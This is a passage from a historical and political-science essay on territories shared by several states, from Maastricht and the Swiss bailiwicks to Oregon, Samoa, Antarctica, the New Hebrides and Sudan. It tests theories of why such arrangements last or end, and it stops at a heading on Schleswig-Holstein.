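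In 1579 the Spanish army stormed Maastricht after the city sided with the Dutch revolt. Both lords punished Maastricht by taking over the choice of its officials. From 1580 the council had two equal halves, each with a high bailiff, a burgomaster, seven aldermen, four sworn councillors and a paymaster. The lords' commissioners also supervised the city's finances.

When the Dutch Republic captured Maastricht from Spain in 1632, under the surrender treaty it took over only the duke of Brabant's rights, though it could easily have abolished the bishop's share. Berkvens attributes this to respect for existing law, a wish for goodwill in Liège and France, and a fear of trouble with the emperor and the German princes. The Dutch appointed only Calvinists to their half of the council, so Protestants and Catholics now governed the mostly Catholic city in equal numbers.

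Although rule over Maastricht was shared, the Dutch alone controlled its garrison and paid for most of it, as Dormans (2018) shows in *Geld voor het garnizoen*, a study of the city's finances. Maastricht guarded the Meuse, one of the main routes for an invasion of the Republic. In 1734–35 about 7,000 of the Republic's 54,000 soldiers were stationed there, more than in any other garrison town. The city council had no authority over the troops, and the military governor had none over the council.

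Maastricht's garrison cost far more than the city brought in. Dormans estimates the soldiers' pay in 1742–43 at almost 1.7 million guilders. Neither the Dutch nor the bishop of Liège taxed the inhabitants directly. The Dutch received about 3,000 guilders a year, mostly from old tolls, and the bishop less than 2,000.

Under a settlement of 1635, the city housed some of the troops at its own expense, up to 3,000 foot soldiers and four companies of cavalry. Soldiers spent most of their pay locally, and taxes on their beer helped fill the city's treasury.

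The bishop did limit how the Dutch could raise money. They probably wanted to introduce the taxes they levied elsewhere, but the bishop would have demanded half. In 1640 the Dutch gave the city a toll on river traffic to pay for the garrison. The bishop objected and received 9,000 guilders a year in compensation, against the wishes of the Dutch Council of State, which ran the army's finances.

Maastricht was a valuable fortress, but the stakes of sharing it were not high for the Dutch. They already had the soldiers, the gates and the river, so abolishing the bishop's share would have brought them only some court fees, half the council seats and a little over a thousand guilders in tolls. The bishop would have gained much more from sole control, but he had no army that could take it. The two lords shared civil government equally, while the Dutch alone controlled defence, and this is probably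 part of why the arrangement lasted. If the garrison had been half Dutch and half Liégeois, each lord would have worried that the other's troops might open the gates to an enemy.

The joint rule of Maastricht by the Dutch Republic and the bishop of Liège survived two French occupations. The bishop at the time of the first was also archbishop of Cologne, and in that role he had allied himself with Louis XIV against the Dutch. The French took the city in 1673 and strengthened its defences, largely to plans by the engineer Vauban. When the Dutch army returned, the Republic accepted the bishop as co-lord again despite his alliance with France. The French captured Maastricht again in 1748, and the two lords resumed sharing it afterwards. French troops ended the arrangement in 1794.

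### The Swiss common bailiwicks: turns in office and yearly accounts

The cantons of the old Swiss Confederacy, a league of small states without a central government, also ruled conquered districts together. Each district belonged to several cantons but never to all of them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Common bailiwicks in Switzerland*. Eight cantons held the county of Baden, seven conquered Thurgau from Austria in 1460, and twelve shared Lugano and other Italian-speaking districts.

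The cantons took turns appointing a bailiff to govern each district on behalf of them all. *Shared Lordship, Authority, and Administration* (Head 2008) gives the example of Kaspar von Graffenried, from a leading family in Protestant Bern, who was serving a two-year term as bailiff of Baden in about 1617. He acted for all eight cantons, most of them Catholic. Turns came round faster in smaller districts such as Uznach, where Schwyz and Glarus alternated every two years.

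With eight cantons and two-year terms, each canton waited 14 years between turns. A partner with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would value a turn 14 years away at less than a quarter of one now. The threat of losing the next turn could therefore do little to stop a bailiff from enriching himself, so the cantons needed another check. Their envoys met each year for the *Jahrrechnung*, or annual accounting, where they examined the bailiffs' accounts and divided the surplus. Bailiffs' terms began and ended at these meetings.

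The records of these meetings are full of complaints about the turns. Some bailiffs moved in early, and others were still there after their successors had taken over, so the envoys resolved that each must arrive and leave on time. Some bailiffs also told subjects who wanted to appeal to the cantons to go to the bailiff's own canton. Reform was difficult because any new rule first affected whichever canton was next in line. In 1627 the envoy from Zug complained that new rules for all the bailiwicks were bad for bailiffs and would affect Zug's bailiffs first in several places, according to *Deutsche gemeine Vogteien überhaupt*, a collection of decisions on the German-speaking districts. His complaint implies that a term as bailiff was worth money.

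A canton that tried to seize a bailiwick would have faced all the others, so there was little danger that one would try. The Reformation changed this by dividing the cantons into two blocs. Zurich and Bern became Protestant, while Lucerne, Uri, Schwyz, Unterwalden and Zug stayed Catholic. The five Catholic cantons were a majority of the rulers in most German-speaking bailiwicks, including Thurgau, where many people were Protestant.

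The blocs went to war in 1529, 1531, 1656 and 1712, and quarrels over religion in the shared districts helped to cause the wars. The Catholics won in 1531 and 1656 and kept their majority. In 1712 Zurich and Bern won, and the Peace of Aarau changed who ruled what:

| District | Rulers before 1712 | Rulers after 1712 |
|---|---|---|
| Baden | Zurich, Bern, Glarus and the five Catholic cantons | Zurich, Bern and Glarus |
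| Lower Freie Ämter | Zurich, Glarus and the five Catholic cantons | Zurich, Bern and Glarus |
| Upper Freie Ämter | Zurich, Glarus and the five Catholic cantons | The same seven and Bern |
| Thurgau | Zurich, Glarus and the five Catholic cantons | The same seven and Bern |

The victors excluded their rivals from Baden and the lower Freie Ämter, which lay between Zurich's lands and Bern's. In Thurgau they left the Catholic cantons their shares, added one for Bern and gave the two faiths equal legal standing. The bailiwicks survived the war, with shares that reflected the new balance of power. Fearon's theory suggests that partners could adjust their shares like this without fighting. The Swiss adjusted theirs only after a war, perhaps because the Catholic cantons had no reason to give up their majority until Zurich and Bern had beaten them.

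Historians have often argued that the bailiwicks held the Confederation together. The Catholic and Protestant cantons had little other common business, and their envoys had to meet every year to settle the accounts, even when relations were bad. A canton that left the league would also have put its share of the revenue at risk. This is plausible, and the Catholic cantons did stay after losing Baden in 1712, when they still had shares elsewhere to protect. But the bailiwicks also caused many of the cantons' disputes. The cantons had been allies before they conquered these districts, and they had other reasons to stay together, such as the powerful states around them.

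### What kept the partners sharing

In all three cases the partners could divide the revenue in any proportion, but so could the partners in Armenia, where the sharing failed. Separate officials were essential in Maastricht, where each lord had his own court, but the Swiss cantons relied on a single bailiff who answered to all of them.

The Swiss bailiwicks are best explained by the cantons' wish to preserve their wider relationship. A similar motive helps to explain Maastricht, since the Dutch did not want to offend the Holy Roman Empire over a few court fees. It cannot explain Cyprus, because the caliphs and Byzantine emperors were at war for most of the period. Shared rule lasted there because neither side could hold the island securely against the other's fleet. Maastricht did not need such a balance, since the Dutch could have removed the bishop at any time.

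In Cyprus and Maastricht, as in Andorra and Moresnet, the partners dealt with military control separately from money and courts. The lords of Andorra agreed not to build fortresses, the treaty on Moresnet kept both armies out, and the Muslims removed their garrison from Cyprus. In Maastricht one partner had all the troops. These arrangements made it less likely that one partner would use the shared territory to attack the other, or seize it for fear that the other would seize it first. The Swiss districts fit this pattern less well, since Zurich and Bern took Baden partly for its position.

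These cases weaken the claim that only worthless territory can stay shared, but they do not refute the low-stakes explanation. All three territories were valuable, but a partner would usually have lost more in a war or a quarrel with its neighbours than it would have gained by seizing the rest. When that changed, as in Cyprus in 965 and in Baden in 1712, the stronger side took more.

France conquered Maastricht in 1794 and Switzerland in 1798, so neither arrangement ended because its partners fell out. How long they would otherwise have lasted is unknown. A balance between partners does not protect a territory from an outsider stronger than all of them, and sharing may make it harder to defend, since each partner can leave the expense to the others.

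Neither Maastricht nor the Swiss bailiwicks returned to shared rule after Napoleon's defeat, although a French decree had restored Andorra's in 1806. The bishop of Liège no longer had a state, and the Congress of Vienna gave Maastricht to the Netherlands. Thurgau and Ticino, the Italian-speaking region that includes Lugano, had become cantons in 1803, and Baden had become part of the new canton of Aargau. The Andorrans had kept trying to pay their French lord in 1793 because having two lords suited them. The people of Thurgau had lived under eight lords, with a new bailiff every two years, and once they had their own government they had no reason to want the old one back.

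## Distant territories: Oregon, Samoa, two Pacific atolls and Antarctica

Britain and the United States shared three territories thousands of miles from London and Washington. These were the Oregon Country on the Pacific coast of North America, the islands of Samoa, which they ran with Germany, and the Pacific atolls of Canton and Enderbury. Because two of the partners were the same each time, comparing the three makes it easier to see what else mattered. The arrangements lasted 28 years in Oregon, 10 in Samoa and 40 on the atolls, although all three should have done well if Samuels is right that distance helps condominiums last.

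None of these territories was a condominium in the strict sense, which for Samuels requires each partner to accept that the territory belongs to it jointly with the other. In Oregon and on the atolls, Britain and the United States kept their rival claims and agreed to postpone the question of sovereignty. In Samoa, all three powers recognised a Samoan king. But each partner had to choose between keeping to the arrangement and trying to gain more, so the cases can be used to test what makes sharing last.

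### Oregon: open to both, governed by neither

The Oregon Country ran from the Rocky Mountains to the Pacific, and from the northern border of present-day California to the southern tip of Alaska. In 1818 American negotiators proposed dividing it along the 49th parallel, already the border east of the Rockies. The British wanted the Columbia River, further south, because their fur traders depended on it. The two governments could not agree, so they left the region "free and open" to the ships and citizens of both for ten years, without affecting either country's claims. The Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency, reprints the agreement in a collection of treaties.

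According to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Oregon Treaty*, Britain and the United States shared the right to settle and trade in Oregon, but not sovereignty over it. They set up no joint court, police force or tax. In 1827 they renewed the agreement with no end date and let either side leave with one year's notice.

Britain benefited more at first. The Hudson's Bay Company, which held the British licence for the fur trade, ran dozens of posts from its headquarters on the Columbia, and in the 1820s its staff were the only white people living in the region all year. William Huskisson, one of the British negotiators in 1826, thought the region mattered little to Britain, and Congress repeatedly refused to pass bills to colonise it. The region was close to irrelevant to both governments, although neither would accept the other's proposed boundary. The Americans wanted a deep-water port on Puget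 Sound, and a boundary along the Columbia would have denied them one.

American missionaries arrived in 1834 and sent home reports of rich farmland in the Willamette Valley, south of the Columbia. Malaria had just killed perhaps 90 per cent of the native people there and along the lower river. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Oregon Becomes American* gives these figures for what followed:

| Year | Settlers in the Willamette Valley |
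|---|---|
| 1841 | About 150 Americans |
| 1842 | More than 100 new arrivals |
| 1843 | About 900 new arrivals |
| 1845 | About 6,000 people of European descent in all, and about 500 Kalapuyans, the valley's original inhabitants |

The Washington Secretary of State's *Territorial Timeline* puts arrivals in 1843 at 875 by October, so most of the 6,000 must have come in the next two years. Americans eventually outnumbered British colonists by more than six to one, according to *The Oregon Treaty*, a page by the Canadian public broadcaster Knowledge Network.

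The settlers soon began to govern themselves. When a rich cattle owner died in 1841 without a will or heirs, they elected a judge to deal with his estate. In 1843, at meetings about protecting their livestock from wolves, they decided to form a provisional government. Nearly all the British residents walked out. The new government's laws let a settler claim up to a square mile of land, but Britain did not recognise these claims.

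The American government had not sent these settlers, but some of its politicians saw how useful they were. In 1843 Senator John C. Calhoun recommended "wise and masterly inactivity", meaning letting settlement decide the boundary. This would let the United States quietly defect from the joint arrangement without any decision in Washington.

### Why Oregon ended in a treaty

The settlers wanted secure title to their farms, which neither country could guarantee as long as both claimed the land. The condition for equal sharing leaves this out, because it assumes that a territory yields as much when two states share it as when one owns it, which was roughly true of furs but not of farmland.

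Suppose open access to the territory is worth 5 to each country, while the whole territory under a single government would be worth 100. If the two countries divide it equally, each half is worth 50. If they fight with even odds and each side loses 30 in the war, each can expect a net gain of 20. Either country would rather fight than go on sharing, but both would much rather divide the land than fight. A rise in the territory's value can therefore end sharing even between equally strong countries, but it need not cause a war if they can agree on a border.

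War would have been expensive for both countries, whatever Oregon was worth, because they would have fought it mainly on the American east coast and the Great Lakes. In February 1846 the American minister in London reported that Britain was ready to commission about thirty large warships. The United States was also drifting into a war with Mexico. The Smithsonian notes in a lesson plan for schools that Southerners in Congress refused to risk a war over Oregon and that British leaders did not want to damage their trade with the United States. Britain was also facing famine in Ireland and wanted American wheat.

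Oregon was becoming more valuable to Americans and less valuable to the British. The fur trade was less profitable by 1845, and other industries were slow to develop, according to *Boundary Disputes and Manifest Destiny*, a chapter of a Canadian textbook published by BCcampus. The Hudson's Bay Company moved its regional headquarters north to Vancouver Island that year. The British foreign secretary's brother, a naval captain who visited the island, said he "would not give one of the barren hills of Scotland" for it.

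In Fearon's theory, a declining partner may attack early because it expects worse terms later. Britain was the declining partner in Oregon, and it could have tried to keep the Americans out in the 1820s, when the Hudson's Bay Company had the region almost to itself. It probably held back because the land was not worth the trouble. Most American settlers later moved south of the Columbia, to land the British had been offering to give up since the 1820s. The migration explains why the Americans would no longer leave the question open, but it explains less well why the British gave way north of the river, where few Americans lived.

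Politics made the end of joint occupation in Oregon more dangerous than it needed to be. President James Polk called the American claim to Oregon "clear and unquestionable" in his inaugural address of March 1845, but in July he offered to divide the territory at the 49th parallel. The British minister in Washington rejected the offer without asking London, and Polk withdrew it. That December he asked Congress to approve the one year's notice required to end the arrangement, and Congress agreed in April 1846.

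The notice clause let Polk end the sharing, and satisfy the expansionists in his party, without seizing anything or breaking the treaty. The British then proposed terms, and the two governments signed a new treaty on 15 June. It set the mainland border at the 49th parallel, which the Americans had first proposed 28 years earlier. Britain kept all of Vancouver Island, and the Hudson's Bay Company kept its property and the right to navigate the Columbia.

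The Oregon Treaty of 1846 was vague about which channel the border followed at sea, so Britain and the United States both went on claiming the San Juan Islands. After a confrontation in 1859 that began with the shooting of a pig, each stationed troops there. The two garrisons shared the islands without fighting until 1872, when the German emperor, as arbitrator, awarded them to the United States.

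### Samoa: three powers and one judge

Samoa had a king, and Germany, Britain and the United States wanted to use the islands for trade and for their navies. Their treaty of 1889, *General Act-Samoan Islands*, recognised Samoa as independent and neutral and forbade any of them to exercise "separate control". It restored a former king, Malietoa Laupepa, and left the choice of his successors to Samoan custom.

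Samuels writes that a tribunal of the three powers' representatives settled disputes by simple majority. He concludes that three or more equally powerful partners can leave decisions to a majority, but warns that this can be divisive and would rather have an independent body settle disputes. The treaty article he cites for the tribunal concerns foreigners' land claims. It set up a commission to which each power named one member, but the commission could only report on disputed claims, and a court made the final decision.

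The court's only judge was the chief justice of Samoa. The three powers had to choose him together, and if they could not agree, the king of Sweden and Norway could name him. A majority of the powers could have him removed, but they could not overrule him. The port of Apia, which had an elected council, also had a way to break deadlocks. According to the *Act Respecting Samoa*, the three powers' consuls had to approve the council's regulations unanimously, and if they could not, the chief justice decided.

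This was a sensible way of breaking deadlocks over harbour dues and sanitation. But the treaty also gave the chief justice the power to settle any dispute over who was king. It provided that such a question "shall not lead to war", and the three governments promised to accept his decision.

Laupepa died in 1898. The chief justice, an American, ruled in favour of Laupepa's son Tanumafili, whom Britain and the United States supported. Germany supported a rival chief, Mata'afa Iosefo, despite its promise. Mata'afa's followers went to war with Tanumafili's, and British and American forces fought on Tanumafili's side. The fighting killed or wounded about 150 people.

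The ruling on the throne mattered far more than any ruling on port regulations because it would decide which power had a friend governing the islands. A judge without troops could not make Germany accept it. Majority voting would probably have done no better, since Germany would have lost by two votes to one. When three states share a territory, each has to fear that the other two will combine against it, and majority voting lets them do so lawfully.

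Samuels blames the failure on the three powers' lack of sovereignty over Samoa. He is partly right, because if they had governed it openly, they would have had no throne to quarrel over, but they would still have had to agree on who governed in their name.

The three powers ended the arrangement in December 1899. Germany took the western islands and the United States the eastern ones, though Samuels writes as if the United States received all the islands. Britain gave up its claim in return for concessions elsewhere, including part of the Solomon Islands. Fearon argues that when a good seems impossible to divide, one side can compensate the other with something else, as the powers did here.

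Samoa's distance probably made it easier for the three powers to end their shared rule. A British government could exchange rights in one group of Pacific islands for another without voters at home feeling that they had lost part of their country. For the same reason, distance also lowered the risk of war among the three powers.

### Canton and Enderbury: an airport and two dormant claims

Canton and Enderbury lie about 3,000 kilometres south of Hawaii. The United States based its claim on an 1856 law that let Americans claim islands with deposits of guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser. Britain treated the islands as part of its own Phoenix group. According to Samuels, Britain was mainly interested in the islands' phosphate and the United States in landing sites for aircraft.

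Long-distance flying made the atolls worth disputing in the 1930s. In March 1937 Britain attached them to its colony of the Gilbert and Ellice Islands. In June an American and a British warship confronted each other at Canton, and in August the British set up a radio station there. Seven American colonists landed in March 1938, and President Franklin Roosevelt's government reasserted the American claim.

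In April 1939 the two governments agreed to control the islands jointly for fifty years, and after that until both wanted to change or end the arrangement. Neither gave up its claim. Each appointed one official to the administration. An American company acceptable to the US government could build and run an airport on Canton, but it had to provide facilities for British aircraft for an agreed fee.

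Samuels leaves the islands out because neither power cared about governing them, but both had wanted them enough to send warships. The agreement lowered the stakes by giving each partner most of what it wanted, much as the treaty on Moresnet had guaranteed both states' industries a supply of zinc. Once the Americans had an airport and the British could land at it, neither would have gained much by owning the atoll. The two countries were also close allies from 1941, so seizing the islands would have harmed either country far more than owning them would have helped it.

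Pan American Airways used Canton as a stop between Hawaii and New Zealand. The airport closed in 1968, probably because newer aircraft could cross the ocean without refuelling there. The closure left the partners with little to share, though they had not quarrelled.

The rest of the Phoenix group belonged to a British colony that became independent as Kiribati on 12 July 1979. The Americans left Canton that day. In September the United States signed a treaty accepting Kiribati's sovereignty over fourteen islands, including the two atolls, while keeping some military rights. The condominium therefore ended ten years early. Neither partner tried to keep the atolls, because Britain was leaving the region anyway and the United States could secure what it still cared about by dealing with Kiribati. Keeping two nearly empty atolls would also have harmed American relations with the new state from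 the start.

The islands mattered so little to either partner that neither had any reason to take the other's share, or to refuse a third party that wanted the islands more than the partners did.

### Antarctica: claims that cannot grow

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1959 the claimants and five other states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty.

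Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a state does not give up its claim by signing, and no state has to recognise another's claim. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Normally a state strengthens its title to disputed land by occupying and governing it, and weakens its title by letting a rival do so without protest. Each claimant therefore has a reason to respond whenever the other raises a flag or builds a hut. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes that reason because, in terms of Powell's theory, it prevents a state's actions today from improving its legal position later.

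Much like the Antarctic Treaty, the earlier agreements between Britain and the United States on Oregon and Canton left all claims unaffected. That clause failed in Oregon because American settlers changed the situation anyway. Their presence did not strengthen the American claim in law, but no American president could have handed the Willamette Valley to Britain in 1846. Nobody can farm in Antarctica or raise a family there without supplies from outside, so no state has been able to gain control by settling it. The treaty's clause and the climate probably work together, and the clause alone would be much weaker.

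The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and lets voting states inspect one another's stations at any time. When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, both kept the war out of the treaty area and stayed in the treaty. This is good evidence that the arrangement can survive a war between its members, though the Antarctic claims would have brought the winner little.

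The hardest test would be a resource that someone could extract at a profit. In 1988 the members agreed on rules for mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and a protocol of 1991 banned all mining except for scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though people often assume it ends in 2048. From that year any state with a vote can call a conference to review it, but the members could lift it only if they had binding rules on mining to replace it. Mining under thick ice or in seas full of icebergs would be extremely expensive, so no state has yet had much to gain by breaking the ban.

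States still compete in ways the treaty allows. A member that did not sign in 1959 has to carry out substantial research in Antarctica to get a vote, and it usually demonstrates that research by building a station. Stations therefore bring influence, even though they cannot support a territorial claim. China opened its fifth in 2024.

### Does distance help?

Samuels's claim about distance fits the record poorly. Most of the oldest shared territories, such as Andorra, Maastricht and the Swiss bailiwicks, bordered at least one of their partners. That comparison is a little unfair because those arrangements began before European states had distant colonies to share, so this table includes only arrangements that began after 1815. The one new case is Sakhalin, a large island off Russia's Pacific coast, just north of Japan. Samuels classes it as a frontier condominium.

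| Territory | Position | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moselle, Sauer and Our rivers | On the partners' border | 210 years so far | Continues |
| Neutral Moresnet | On the partners' border | 103 years | German annexation, then award to Belgium |
| New Hebrides | Distant | 74 years | Independence |
| Antarctica | Distant from most partners | 65 years so far, from when the treaty took effect | Continues |
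| Canton and Enderbury | Distant | 40 years | Transfer to Kiribati |
| Oregon | Distant at first | 28 years | Partition |
| Sakhalin | Next to both partners | 20 years | Japan ceded its share to Russia |
| Samoa | Distant | 10 years | Partition |
| Schleswig-Holstein | On Prussia's border | 2 years | Prussia took it after a war |

The longest and shortest arrangements were both on borders, and the distant ones lasted for periods in between. Moresnet outlasted the New Hebrides, which Samuels considers the best example of a colonial condominium, by 29 years. Nine cases are too few to show that border condominiums last longer, but they don't support the claim that distant ones do.

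Decolonisation ended only some of the distant condominiums. Canton and the New Hebrides ended with independence, so Samuels could reply that they might otherwise have lasted much longer. But the Oregon and Samoa condominiums ended at the height of colonial expansion, because the partners themselves wanted to stop sharing.

His reasoning also assumes that a territory stays equally far away from everyone. Oregon was remote from both countries in 1818. By 1843 families could reach it from Missouri by wagon, but the British still faced a long sea voyage. Canton atoll became useful with one generation of aircraft and was no longer needed after the next arrived.

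Samuels is right that border territories cause their partners more daily trouble, as the smuggling at Moresnet did. But the partners in a border territory usually have to keep dealing with each other whatever happens to it, and neither can easily give up its share. Governments found distant places easier to give up. Japan exchanged its share of Sakhalin for the Kuril Islands in 1875, and Britain gave up Samoa in a similar bargain in 1899.

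## How much did the rules matter? The New Hebrides, Sudan and Schleswig-Holstein

From 1906 to 1980, Britain and France shared the New Hebrides, a south-west Pacific island chain that is now Vanuatu. Samuels suggests that anyone designing a new condominium should study this one closely. Its rules were far more detailed than those for Sudan or Schleswig-Holstein, so comparing the three gives some idea of how much rules help a condominium last.

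### How Britain and France ran the New Hebrides

By the 1880s British, Australian and French settlers were living in the New Hebrides. In 1887 Britain and France set up a commission of naval officers to protect them. According to *Custom, Pluralism, and Realism in Vanuatu*, the commission gave the settlers some security but no administration or civil law. No court could try an islander who attacked a settler, or decide which of two settlers owned a plantation. The 1906 convention, reprinted by the Pacific Islands Treaty Series (1906), was supposed to solve both problems.

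Another purpose of joint rule was to guard against "the possible appearance of a third Power", according to 1907 instructions to British and French officials that Samuels quotes. Britain and France probably had Germany in mind, since it had taken the western islands of Samoa a few years earlier.

The islands were worth little to either government. They produced hardly anything but copra, the dried flesh of coconuts, and British officials had long tried to avoid acquiring colonies in the region. The Australian government cared more, and in 1902 it supported a group of Australians who founded a farming settlement there, hoping to strengthen Britain's position against France. French settlers still came to outnumber British ones by two to one. Each government mainly wanted to keep the islands out of other hands, so buffer value explains the start of the condominium fairly well.

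Britain and France revised the rules in 1914 but did not ratify the new version until 1922. The text, in HMSO's *Protocol Respecting the New Hebrides* (1922), provided for the following:

- Government: each power had a High Commissioner, who usually lived elsewhere, and a Resident Commissioner in the islands. The two sides had to issue local laws jointly, and the heaviest penalty these could carry was a month's confinement or a £20 fine.
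- Districts: each had one British and one French agent.
- Police: there were two forces of equal size, one under each Resident Commissioner. When they acted together, the two commissioners directed them jointly.
- Nationals: each power kept sovereignty over its own citizens and companies. Citizens of other countries had a month to choose which of the two legal systems to live under.
- Money: each power paid for its own administration. Local taxes, fines and postal receipts paid for most joint services, such as roads, harbours and public health, and the two governments split any deficit equally.
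- Joint Court: Britain and France each appointed one judge, and the king of Spain chose a president who was neither British nor French. If only one government wanted to remove the president, the king decided.
- Defence: neither power could build fortifications.

Under these rules the partners seldom had to agree on anything that mattered much. A British court tried British settlers and a French court tried French ones, so neither government had to let the other's judges convict its citizens. France and Spain argued for 24 years before they adopted a similar rule for Pheasant Island.

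The same rule made it hard to protect the islanders who worked for settlers. The two agents in each district had to tour it together at least three times a year and visit everyone who employed islanders at least once a year. But only the agent of the employer's own nationality could intervene, so a British agent who found a French planter mistreating his workers could do no more than listen to the explanations and write a report.

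### The "Pandemonium"

Critics called the New Hebrides condominium the "pandemonium" because it had two of almost everything, according to the South Pacific WWII Museum's *A pandemonium*. *New Hebrides Condominium*, a British brief from the late 1970s, describes two national administrations, each with its own medical services, and a third, joint administration. The schools were also separate. Britain and France only began to merge the three administrations in 1978, two years before independence.

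Britain and France planned to share a police barracks and an adjacent prison in the New Hebrides, but according to the University of Auckland Library, neither was built. Architects in Sydney had designed the barracks with matching wings for the two forces. The French kept the barracks and prison they already had, and the British built their own.

Woodward's *A Political Memoir of the Anglo-French Condominium of the New Hebrides* (2014) describes how little the two governments spent. When he joined the British administration in 1953, the Resident Commissioner had five or six expatriate officers. Most of the joint departments worked in cramped rooms on the ground floor of a dilapidated building, which the two governments did not replace until the late 1960s.

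Disagreements could also leave the islands without basic services. The Australian airline Qantas flew to the capital, Port Vila, by flying boat, and gave a year's notice that it would stop by July 1955 because the route lost money. It could have landed ordinary aircraft at the wartime airfield if the field had met Australian standards, but the French government thought these unnecessarily high, and nobody finished the work in time. Port Vila then waited more than a year before a French airline began flying there.

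Woodward also recalls an informal agreement that the two national flags should fly at the same height. Probably in 1954, a French official telephoned to ask whether the British would mind if the French flag flew from higher ground, because the French Residency had moved up the hill. Woodward, who was very junior and had never heard of the agreement, replied without asking his superiors that they didn't mind. By then the two governments no longer cared much even about the symbols of equality.

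The Joint Court was the part of the design closest to the independent body that Samuels recommends for settling disputes between partners. But the post of neutral president lapsed in 1939, partly because Spain had abolished its monarchy in 1931. For the last 41 years of the condominium, the court had one British and one French judge and nobody to break a tie. Samuels describes the court's neutral member but doesn't mention that the post lapsed. If a neutral judge had been essential, the partners should have got on noticeably worse after 1939, and there is little sign that they did.

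The Second World War could have set the British and French administrations in the New Hebrides against each other. After France's defeat in June 1940, the Vichy government became hostile to Britain and claimed authority over France's colonies. The French Resident Commissioner sided with Charles de Gaulle's Free French within weeks, so the two administrations remained allies. His decision probably did more to protect the condominium than any of its rules.

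### Islanders without a nationality

Samuels praises the New Hebrides for its "effectiveness in incorporating local traditions", and the 1914 rules give this some support. Under them, officials were to collect the islanders' laws and customs into a code and set up Native Courts. But the officials would decide which customs were compatible with humanity and public order. A British or French agent presided over each court. Where a district had only one court, the two agents took turns of thirty days and drew lots to decide who went first. Two islanders sat beside the agent but could only advise him.

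Britain and France also agreed that no islander could become a citizen or protected subject of either power while in the islands. The islanders were therefore stateless in their own country and needed a document signed by both Resident Commissioners to travel abroad. This rule helped the partners because neither could gain an advantage by signing up islanders as its nationals.

Under the 1906 convention, the Joint Court applied French law to an islander who had harmed a Frenchman and English law to one who had harmed a Briton. The convention gave islanders an official advocate, but a settler accused of harming an islander went before a court of the settler's own country.

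The convention's land rules favoured settlers who had bought early, before any court existed to check the sales. An islander who challenged a recent or unregistered deed could argue that the seller had not understood it, or that the buyer had broken its terms. If the buyer had registered the deed before 1896, neither argument counted. If Europeans had already resold the land to each other in good faith, the islander generally could not challenge the deed at all, although the court could award compensation or set some land aside for his people.

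Land became the main grievance. By the 1960s settlers were clearing more of the interior, and disputes over land led islanders to form one of the earliest nationalist movements in Melanesia. Griffin, an American journalist, reported that US developers were dividing land on Espiritu Santo, the largest island, into plots for sale. He thought this might lead to "serious conflict, or a new kind of happy cooperation".

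The islanders had little say in government for most of this time. In 1969 they held 12 of the 30 seats on a council that could only advise. The first elected assembly came in 1975, 69 years after the condominium began, and the two Resident Commissioners could veto its decisions.

### Why the condominium ended at independence

Neither Britain nor France ever tried to take the New Hebrides from the other. Doing so would have brought some copra but high administrative costs, and would have damaged relations with a close ally. By the 1970s sole control was worth even less, because colonies had become an embarrassment. Britain had given up Fiji in 1970 and was preparing to leave the Solomon Islands, which became independent in 1978.

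France was less willing to leave, probably because it feared that independence there would encourage calls for it in neighbouring New Caledonia, which France still holds. Neither power could change the islands' status without the other, so their disagreement over how to end the condominium probably made it last some years longer than Britain wanted.

The main independence party, the Vanua'aku Pati, boycotted the 1977 election and set up its own provisional government. The islands became self-governing in 1978, and the party's leader, Walter Lini, became chief minister in November 1979. In 1980, shortly before independence, a movement on Espiritu Santo tried to secede with the support of some French settlers. Britain and France disagreed about using force, and the troops they eventually sent together did little to stop the revolt. After independence on 30 July, Lini's government ended the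 revolt with the help of soldiers from Papua New Guinea.

The revolt was the most serious crisis the partners faced, and their joint police and joint command were of little use. The two governments still did not fight each other, because both were leaving. The new constitution returned all land to its customary owners, which reversed the arrangement the Joint Court was set up to protect.

If the New Hebrides worked this badly and still lasted 74 years, good design cannot be the main reason it survived. The rules arguably worked well for Britain and France, which had written them for themselves, and they kept most everyday disputes from reaching London and Paris. But separate courts and matching police forces would not have stopped either government if it had badly wanted the islands.

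### Sudan: two flags and one government

Britain and Egypt agreed to share Sudan in January 1899, after British and Egyptian troops had conquered it. Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882, so the partners were never equal. Samuels cites an August 1898 instruction from the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to Lord Cromer, his representative in Cairo. Cromer was to tell the Egyptians that the British government considered itself to have "a predominant voice in all matters connected with the Sudan" and expected them to follow any advice it gave them about Sudan. Salisbury justified this by the military and financial help Britain had just provided.

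The agreement put all civil and military power in the hands of a governor-general. Egypt's ruler, the khedive, could appoint him only on Britain's recommendation and dismiss him only with Britain's consent. The first three governors-general were British officers who also commanded the Egyptian army.

According to Samuels, Britain did not annex Sudan because its claim rested on Egypt's older one, so it needed Egypt as a partner. Britain had very little at stake, even though Sudan covered 2.5 million square kilometres, because it already had nearly everything that annexation would have given it. Egypt also helped to cover the costs in the early years.

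Egypt had much more to gain from sole control, because almost all its water comes through Sudan, but it was too weak to take it. On 19 November 1924 gunmen in Cairo shot Sudan's governor-general, Sir Lee Stack, who died the next day. In response, Britain forced Egypt to withdraw its troops from Sudan. After that Egypt was a partner in little more than name, yet the condominium lasted another 31 years. In 1929 Britain agreed to limit how much Nile water Sudan could take, which gave Egypt's main interest some protection but gave Egypt no part in governing.

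In October 1951 Egypt renounced the 1899 agreement and proclaimed its own king as king of Sudan, but British officials went on governing much as before. Since Egypt could cancel the agreement with so little effect, the agreement was not what had kept the arrangement going.

The officers who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952 found a better way to get Britain out. They dropped his claim to Sudan and supported the right of the Sudanese to decide their own future, which Britain could hardly oppose. They hoped Sudan would then choose to unite with Egypt, but after becoming self-governing in 1953 it chose full independence, which took effect on 1 January 1956.

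Sudan's 57 years as a condominium therefore reflect how long Britain dominated Egypt, and are almost no evidence of how well states can share territory. Samuels's advice that partners should have equal authority is sensible for states of similar strength, but it would not have helped Egypt, because Britain could dictate the terms and would have refused any agreement that gave Egypt a real share. Samuels also reports the accusation that the condominium encouraged the sectarian politics that have divided Sudan since independence.

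### Schleswig-Holstein: a war about Germany

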